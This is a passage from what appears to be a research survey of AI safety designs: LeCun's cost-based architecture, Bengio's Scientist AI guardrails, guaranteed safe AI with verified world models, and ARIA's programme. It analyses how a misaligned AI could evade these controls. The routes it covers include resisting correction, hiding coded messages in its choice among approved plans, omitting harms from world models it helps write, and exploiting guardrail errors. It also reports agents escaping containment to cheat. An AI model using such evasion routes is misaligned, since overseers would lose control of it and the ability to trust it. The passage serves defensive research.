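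The usual reply is that the most capable hybrids are still built around a large learned model. *Aristotle* attributes its results to a combination of large models, guided search and formal verification. AlphaProof's kernel can check proofs but not produce them, and the system needed much less search to find proofs as its network improved. On this view, the symbolic components make a capable model more reliable, but most of the capability comes from training.

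Geometry is the best counterexample, since a system with no network solved 28 of the 30 problems. But geometry has an unusually complete set of rules, and a computer can measure a diagram to find promising points. Nobody has shown that hand-written rules can replace the network across the rest of mathematics, let alone in work where people cannot state exactly what counts as a correct answer.

Marcus's argument is mainly about reliability, so the reply does not refute it. A hybrid can be more trustworthy than a network alone even if the network handles most of the task. But for inner misalignment, the size of the learned part matters. Making plans of its own would do little to help a small network recognize digits, and people can test its concepts one at a time. Nobody can yet read the objectives of a large language model, including one that proposes proofs, programs or plans, and a checker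 limits only the proposals that pass through it.

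## Separating the world model from the goal

An AI system must know a lot about the world to be useful, but the part that holds this knowledge may not need a goal. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed a system in which networks learn to predict what will happen, while people specify outside those networks what counts as a good result. LeCun's system chooses its own actions by minimizing cost functions that people write. Bengio's system only answers questions, giving probabilities that other software can use to block dangerous actions.

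### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that presents no results. LeCun (2023) lists the parts in slides. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes the system's "discomfort" in each state, and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

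The cost module has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the system or a breach of a behavioural rule. Engineers hard-wire it, and training cannot change it. The critic is a trained component that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. In a simplified form, the actor chooses

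$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(s_t) + V(s_T)\Big]$$

Here the world model predicts the states s₁ to s_T that would follow from actions a₁ to a_T. The term I is the intrinsic cost, V is the critic's estimate of all costs after the plan ends, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible futures under the world model.

In an invented example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where another car ought to stop. Perception estimates the position and speed of both cars. The world model predicts a 2% chance that the other car will drive on. If it does, keeping the same speed would cause a collision and slowing down would avoid one. If the cost of a collision is set at 1,000 and the cost of the delay from slowing at 3, keeping speed has an expected cost of 20. The critic adds 1 for the rest of the journey in either case. The totals are 21 for keeping speed and 4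 for slowing, so the car slows down.

LeCun argues that built-in costs would act as guardrails because the system chooses every action by minimizing them. The design removes one source of unknown objectives, since engineers write the planning procedure and the intrinsic cost, and anyone can read both, as with the chess programs that combine hand-written search with learned evaluation.

### Writing the costs

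The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a powerful system controllable and kind. He compares the intrinsic cost to innate human drives, such as the aversion to pain. Some drives are easy to program because a sensor can detect a low battery or a dented bumper, but no simple sensor can detect that another person is suffering.

A cost for human pain would therefore need a trained component to recognize pain, and that component could learn the wrong concept, as the networks in neurosymbolic systems do. If it learned to detect crying, the hard-wired cost would penalize crying instead of pain. Even with a perfect detector, a capable planner could minimize pain by keeping everyone sedated. This would be specification gaming, which a separate goal module does not prevent.

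The critic can also diverge from the intrinsic cost. Suppose it learned in a congested city, where cars that slowed at junctions sat in traffic for a long time. On an empty country road, it might still predict a future cost of 25 after slowing. The total cost would then be 28 for slowing and 21 for keeping speed, so the car would keep its speed even though the cost of a collision had not changed. The CoinRun critic made a similar error when it gave its highest estimates just before the wall instead of the coin. Engineers could correct the car's decision by raising the cost of a collision to a million, but the car would then slow down even for a one-in-10,000 risk, which would have an expected cost of 100.

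*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address its problems. LeCun has compared AI safety to turbojet safety, which engineers achieve by continuous refinement rather than by solving a single problem. Refinement works for a car whose mistakes engineers can observe and correct, but it works less well for a system that can predict that a correction would raise its costs, because it would have a reason to avoid the correction.

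### A system that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to have no reason to act. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and weighs them by plausibility. A neural network called the inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the research organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

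According to the Scientist AI proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only report probabilities and is supposed to have no goals. The proposal defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates who will win has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities.

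The argument that this removes hidden goals depends on how the predictor learns. Given a set of data and a prior (how plausible each theory was before the data), every consistent question has exactly one correct probability. A perfect predictor would therefore have no freedom to choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. The exception is questions that assume something impossible. Any answer to them is equally correct, so the system should reject them. The training data are fixed, and training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The predictor also has no memory that lasts between questions and could store a long-term plan.

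Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives by imitating it. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about its author. For example, its data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system would have to explain why somebody wrote this, and could separately estimate the probability that it is true. It would likewise have to explain why somebody wrote a sentence about planning to seize power, rather than learn to imitate it.

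### Goals inside the predictor

A real predictor will only approximate the correct probabilities. Many networks could reach the same imperfect training score with different errors, and in some the errors might serve a goal. The predictor also has to model people who plan and deceive, so it may contain much of what a planner would need. People could ask it for increasingly detailed explanations, but Bengio and colleagues expect the quick, intuitive estimates at the core of Scientist AI to remain generally uninterpretable.

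Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that only a very particular pattern of errors would be dangerous. They consider harms that require the predictor to underestimate danger across many questions, or by a very large amount. Their central theorem is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

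To explain why R should be tiny, they imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. If they are not, the share could be far larger, because a network uses the same parameters in every conversation. One mislearned concept of harm could cause all 10,000 errors together, and the share might then be close to 1%.

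C is also uncertain. Training routinely finds networks with abilities that random parameters would almost never produce, so it can multiply some properties enormously. The reason to expect a smaller effect on dangerousness is that training never rewards the consequences of an answer. Training would also include questions about harm, and a predictor would lose points for underestimating it. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, which can directly reward a model for influencing its grader. However, a predictor that erred only in situations rare in training would lose very few points.

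The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra once C and R are defined, but nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in language. They argue that using such beliefs to cause harm would still require the rare pattern of errors, so the whole argument depends on how rare that pattern is.

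### Answers that change the world

A system that never acts can still influence people through its answers. Suppose a predictor publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail. Customers stay calm, and 5% is correct. If it had published 90%, customers would have withdrawn their money, and 90% would have been correct. Because either forecast would be accurate, a hidden preference could determine which one the predictor publishes.

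In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the choice among self-fulfilling answers, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world once people have read it. In their 2026 paper, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if the system published each possible answer. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, ordinary code outside the network chooses among them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the least risk of harm. This makes the goal explicit, but people must still write a good rule, which is the difficulty Byrnes raised about LeCun's costs.

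The 2026 paper also tries to define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the future. Suppose a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it moves. If up and down are otherwise equivalent, the predictor should treat them as mirror images. It could not steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a real network's errors could break it.

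### Using predictions to veto actions

A user can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues recognized this in 2025 and proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI should block dangerous questions and answers. That works only if the operator keeps the second copy switched on. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* observes that no theorem about training can stop somebody from building an agent around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that technical measures must be combined with laws and treaties.

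The same kind of veto could restrain agents that other companies build. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate software compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation. In the 2026 design, the software would compare the probability p that harm occurs if the system acts with the probability q if it does nothing. It would block the action if

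$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q} \geq \alpha$$

where α is the limit. With a limit of 1, the software would allow a patch that raised the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.7 on this scale. It would block one that raised the chance to 10%, an increase of 2.4. But if ten allowed patches each added 0.7, the chance would rise from 1% to about 92%. A safe limit for single actions is therefore not enough, and Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would also need to control the total risk. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe option, which would be false for a system that decides whether to call an ambulance.

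*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. It also asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI were equally capable. Bengio and colleagues require a Scientist AI used as a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. The agent could still be worth keeping because it may already be good at carrying out long tasks, while the Scientist AI only judges them. But running both could cost about twice as much as running the agent alone.

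### The Bayesian harm bound

A veto based on a single best guess may miss a danger that only a less likely theory predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when even the most worried of its plausible experts considers the action safe enough, it should not underestimate the risk.

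In an invented example, three theories about a patch have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chances of harm under them are 1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average is 6.2%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the patch. A cautious guardrail would use the 50% from the third theory and block the patch.

The difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible enough to count. Bengio and colleagues rank them from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. (This α is unrelated to the veto limit.) In the example, the third theory's fraction is 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.05 would keep it and a cutoff of 0.2 would not. If S is the set of theories kept, x is the situation and proposed action, and τ* is the true theory, they prove that

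$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \leq \max_{\tau \in S} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This works even if the data come from a changing environment.

They tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined how much each lever paid on average. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used a simple weighted average of the theories, sometimes better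 and sometimes worse.

The guarantee requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A model of the whole world would have far more theories, and the true one might start with a tiny probability. The guardrail would then have to take far-fetched theories into account, some of which would predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities and the possibility that an agent learns to exploit the guardrail's errors.

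The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this assumption would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. If the true theory is missing, the system may settle on the closest available ones, which could still be wrong about harm.

The approach does have an important advantage over a system that learns a single goal, because it can take into account several theories that fit the data. Suppose the true theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records it. No data can distinguish the two as long as the records are accurate. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both, so it can block an action that would falsify the records, provided that the true theory predicts that falsifying them is harmful. The CoinRun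 agent, by contrast, learned to act on only one of the goals that fitted its training.

### LawZero's evidence so far

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and pursued goals nobody had specified. These incidents strengthen the case for an alternative but do not show that Scientist AI would work. LawZero's main result is its 2026 mathematical argument, and the gambling machine is a very small test of one component. The 2026 paper leaves experiments on the full design to future work. It states what the software that labels claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it.

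It is also unknown how much capability, if any, this separation sacrifices. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues predicted that Scientist AI could match or exceed the predictive power of a single large network trained end to end, while being much easier to interpret. They later argued, but have not tested, that because labelling who said what only adds information, a predictor with the same data and computing power could in principle do everything a language model does.

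Testing the full design would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch, to avoid inheriting human drives from an existing one. LawZero's short-term plan is to adapt an existing model as a guardrail, and the 2026 paper suggests that similar experiments could provide evidence about accuracy and safety. But an adapted model might keep goals from its original training, so these experiments could provide stronger evidence about the accuracy of its predictions than about the absence of a hidden goal.

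## How a verified world model is meant to constrain an AI

A guardrail built on Scientist AI would estimate how dangerous an action is. Under the stricter guaranteed safe framework, a plan may go ahead only if it comes with checkable evidence that it meets a written safety standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares today's AI testing to early bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar theory for AI.

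### Three components

The world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether a plan meets the specification according to the world model. If M is the set of world models that fit the evidence so far, and π is the plan, the guarantee is

$$P_m(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

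The probability of harm under the plan is at most ε in every model still consistent with the evidence, so nobody has to decide which model is right. Bengio's cautious guardrail applies the same principle by acting on the most worrying of its plausible theories.

A model can also list possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. For example, it might give a valve a one-in-1,000 chance of sticking, but specify only that an operator will press one of three buttons. The plan must then be safe whichever button the operator presses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI.

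They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weaker levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models, which experts fully audit at level 3 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4); no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
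| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions, or plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Formal rules for limited properties (3); logic that relies on neural networks to recognize some concepts (4) | Comprehensive hand-written rules (6); everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Informal or standardized tests | Automated searches for failures | A search that measures how much it has yet to cover (8); a sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

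Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a rougher model of the people around it. In a level 4 specification, neural networks supply some of the concepts, so mislearned concepts become a problem again, as they are in neurosymbolic systems.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a tank overflows when its level, x, goes above 10. At each step a controller adds an amount u, which is negative when it drains the tank. Rain and other disturbances add a further amount d, which the world model assumes is at most 0.1:

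$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u + d, \qquad d \leq 0.1$$

While the level is at most 9.5, an AI may choose any u up to 0.3. Above 9.5, a fixed rule sets u to −0.2. That leaves two cases to check:

- If x is at most 9.5, the next level is at most 9.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 9.9.
- If x is between 9.5 and 10, the next level is at most 10 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 9.9.

A tank that starts at or below 10 is therefore at or below 9.9 one step later, and the same argument applies to every later step. The two sums cover infinitely many possible futures, which testing could not do. They also cover every possible AI, because the argument does not depend on why the AI chose a particular u.

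Now suppose a storm can add 0.6 in a single step. From a level of 9.5, the tank can reach 9.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 10.4 and overflow. The proof is still valid, because it rules out overflow only when disturbances are at most 0.1.

Engineers could allow for storms by assuming disturbances of up to 0.6. The AI would then have to stop filling at 9.1, and the drain would have to remove 0.6 per step instead of 0.2. The framework favours models like this, called sound over-approximations, which include everything that can happen along with some things that can't. Using them usually reduces performance somewhat. In this case, the tank would hold less water in dry weather than it safely could.

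### Certificates

The two sums are a small certificate, but finding a certificate for a realistic system may be extremely hard. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the task as a search through candidate proofs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. A 40-step proof with two options at each step would have about a trillion candidates. Dividing the problem into two separate 20-step proofs would reduce the number to about two million.

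Checking a proof only requires going through its steps in order. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, can express all of mainstream mathematics, and a program that checks its proofs takes 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let a huge AI that nobody understands search for a proof, and rely on a checker short enough to read. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but would never let it write the checker.

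A certificate can also be a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of a system so that the dangerous states lie above a threshold no permitted step can cross. In the tank, this number is the water level. It may be impossible for anyone to write such a function for a power grid run by a neural network, but Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, proposes producing certificates for such systems through training. The checker stays small whether the certificate is written or trained. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, since a checker cannot determine whether 0.1 was the right limit for the rain.

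### Why the planner can stay opaque

The framework does not restrict how developers build the AI that proposes plans. If a plan passes the check, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and the axioms of geometry are much simpler than a program that proves theorems from them well.

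In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do not trust the planner at all. They give a machine-checked proof that the software connecting a language model to the outside world blocks every action that breaks the policy, even if the model can return any permitted type of action at any time. The proof still holds if somebody replaces the model with a more capable or hostile one.

Moon and Varshney also list what people must still trust, including the policy, the proof-checking software, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. A flaw in the operating system could break that assumption. The proof does not cover lies, because the rules apply to types of action and not to whether a message is true.

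### What a hidden objective can still do

An AI whose learned objective is to flood the building keeps that objective when engineers connect it to the tank. The verifier only stops the AI from acting on plans that would cause a flood, and only if the world model is accurate. Ammann makes this point in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, which describes the framework as a way to contain an advanced AI and still get useful information from it, rather than a way to change its goals.

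The AI can also choose freely among the plans that pass. Suppose it schedules ten deliveries, each in the morning or the afternoon, and every combination is safe. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible schedules, so its choice carries 10 bits of information. It could use that choice to favour one customer or to send a coded message to another AI. A thousand such schedules would carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of text.

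In reply, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice could convey at most one bit of information. Where this is impractical, the designers could limit how much information the choice conveys. To make the delivery schedule unique, they might ask for the cheapest one and break ties alphabetically. But somebody would then have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which is often much harder than proving that a schedule is safe.

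Counting bits also doesn't measure how much each one matters. An AI that can only answer or decline could still cause a disaster by declining when operators urgently need a plan to cool a reactor.

An AI with a hidden objective could also undermine verification if it helps to write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write parts of the model as programs that people can read, since complex systems may be too difficult for engineers to model by hand. If a model of a chemical plant left out one reaction, the verifier would pass plans that cause harm through that reaction, and an expert might overlook the omission more easily than a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of the specification and have AI help make sure it is complete, but that help could be biased in the same way.

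### Missing harms and wrong models

Because the tank's specification only forbids overflowing, a plan that runs the tank dry or drains it into a neighbour's cellar can still pass. Engineers can add rules against such harms as they think of them in a small system, but they may not be able to list every harm in an open-ended one.

A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), a critical essay by Andrew Dickson, gives the example of a bug in somebody else's database. Programmers can prove that their own software never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a series of ordinary requests from that software might trigger an unknown bug in a server on the other side of the world. To rule this out, the proof would have to include every way the rest of the world can break. The programmers could forbid the software to affect anything outside itself, but then it would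 be useless.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to approximate rules for harm. For example, a limit on reported accidents would allow a plan that discourages people from reporting them. An AI that is better at planning needs a more accurate specification.

Small errors in the world model add up over time. If the model has at most a probability p of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

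$$(1-p)^n$$

over n steps. With p at one in a thousand, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. If the tank's controller acts once a minute, a thousand steps take less than 17 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving plans for limited periods and verifying them again before they continue.

Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that high average accuracy is not enough to make a world model safe. An error in a rare situation may hardly affect the model's accuracy score and still lead to an unsafe decision. The planner makes such errors more likely to matter because its search can exploit them, as Eurisko's search exploited the Traveller rules, even if the planner has no hidden objective.

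### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest claims for proof. They consider it the only path to controllable AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level), because an AI, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible". They would extend the requirement to hardware, so that computer chips would not run uncertified programs and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested that AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal.

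What is provably impossible in a model can still happen in the world. Overflowing was provably impossible for the tank, until the storm.

Their argument that nothing else will work starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If there is no proof that the computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find or check. A memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system has a flaw, and an attacker may also be unable to find a flaw that does exist.

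*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the claim in its title. For example, a program could test even numbers from 4 upward and take a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians had not settled the conjecture by November 2026, and until they do, no sound rulebook can certify the program.

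Settling the conjecture would not remove the general problem. For any sound rulebook, a programmer can write a program that searches for its own safety certificate and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot certify this program, because the program would then take the forbidden action. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though it cannot be certified. Whether a program is safe within a time limit can always be determined, but in the worst case a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program for the whole period.

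Supporters can accept this result. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro says that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that a gatekeeper does not need a verdict on every program, only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the difficulty comes more from deliberately contrived programs than from typical ones. The theorem thus implies some loss of capability, because the gatekeeper has to reject some safe programs, but it does not make the certificates the gatekeeper accepts any less reliable.

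### Dickson's objections

Dickson's doubts are more about the physical world than the theory of computation. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson points out that no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave outside the computer. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing site. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

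The threats that worry people most are the hardest to model. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus affects people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data to start from. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

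Omohundro replies that nobody needs to predict the effects of every DNA sequence. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much more realistic goal, but the board, rather than the proof, would have to make the hard judgment about which sequences are safe, and researchers could not make a new sequence until the board had assessed it. The more ambitious version that Dickson describes also appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where one example is an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a set limit.

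Ammann defends a version between the two. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would be a sound over-approximation, because it would reject every virus that could infect people, along with some useful gene therapies. It would not cover a virus that kills crops. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such biology is wildly beyond current science and compares asking for it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

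Omohundro thinks physicists already have a complete formal account of everything that happens in ordinary life. A commenter replies that engineers do not derive the behaviour of water or semiconductors from fundamental physics. Instead, the commenter says, they use a different approximation for each problem and fit it to experiments, so a chain of proofs would have missing links. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says that verifiable world models are still hard to build.

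Even a perfect proof about a design does not show that the physical machine matches it, since the machine might contain a manufacturing fault or a backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof applies to the system that is answering. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, but people would first have to verify that hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem.

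Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving but saw little evidence that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence. AI now helps with theorem proving on a large scale and has produced machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures, so finding certificates is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. But proving a mathematical conjecture does not require measurements of the physical world, so this progress is much weaker evidence that AI can help with world models.

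### The replies

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, which suggests that accurate models are possible. But the AI's predictions may be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can read, whereas the framework needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders see and challenge those assumptions.

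Because the assumptions are written down, software can also check whether they hold. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and declined co-authorship, objects in a comment on Ammann's reply that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. He also calls the framework "vaporware", a product that exists only in announcements.

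The objection applies to the word "guarantee" more than to the design. The proof for the tank assumes disturbances of at most 0.1, and a monitor can check that assumption. But the monitor would detect a disturbance of 0.6 only after the water had risen, so the tank needs spare room. If the AI has to stop filling at 9.1 instead of 9.5, the level stays at or below 9.5 under ordinary disturbances, and one surprise of 0.6 raises it to 10 at most. The backup system can then open a larger drain. The designers then have to prove only that the backup can always recover from the next step or two, not that the AI's whole plan is safe.

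Ammann accepts that the framework works best where the science is solid, as in electrical grids and supply chains, and poorly where a single person's behaviour matters. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds thinks using verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Ammann hopes to recover some generality by using the same tools to build many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such applications could cover, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

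## What verification has delivered and what it has cost

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, set out in 2024 to build the guaranteed safe framework and try it on real problems. It has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI and now focuses first on securing software, where verification has a good record. Verification has also advanced very quickly in mathematics, and in both fields people can often state exactly what they want to prove.

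### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's original plan was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which check its output before it takes effect. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme at the time.

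Some teams would create languages for world models and specifications, and others would apply the finished system to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. A machine-learning team would develop the AI to connect the two. ARIA set aside a single £18 million grant for that team and invited proposals until 1 October 2025.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Ordinary models would probably soon gain many of the skills the team was supposed to develop, so Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every proposal.

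In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan that moved the £18 million to the tools for writing models and checking proofs. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is offering £20 million for this work, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the funding at £2.5–3.5 million per team. Each team builds security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, while a separate "red team" tries to break into it. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

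ARIA stopped before funding the main machine-learning work, so the cancellation does not show that gatekeepers fail technically. It does suggest that verification is unlikely to replace end-to-end training soon. The programme now expects general AI models to do much of the modelling and proving, so it relies on opaque systems at its core. Ammann lists how much these models can contribute as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

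The new focus also protects against a different danger. A gatekeeper would restrict what a powerful AI may do, while a verified firewall only makes one target harder to attack, so a hostile AI could look for another.

### Verified software under attack

In choosing cybersecurity, ARIA is building on HACMS, a programme at the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. When Dalrymple gave the interview, Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was due to become ARIA's chief executive.

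*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers developed their methods on an open experimental vehicle, such as a quadcopter, so that specialists could transfer them to a paired restricted vehicle, such as a Boeing helicopter. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers knew everything about the system, including its source code, but could reach it only remotely.

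One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its designers proved that its code does what its specification requires. The proof rules out several kinds of bug that hackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. It also guarantees that programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission. Ammann reports that such components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

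A verified microkernel can limit the damage from unverified software. If attackers take over a helicopter's camera program, the microkernel can stop that program from altering the flight controls. It cannot stop the program from sending the pilot a false picture, because the program has permission to send pictures. The same limits would apply to an AI component with a hidden objective.

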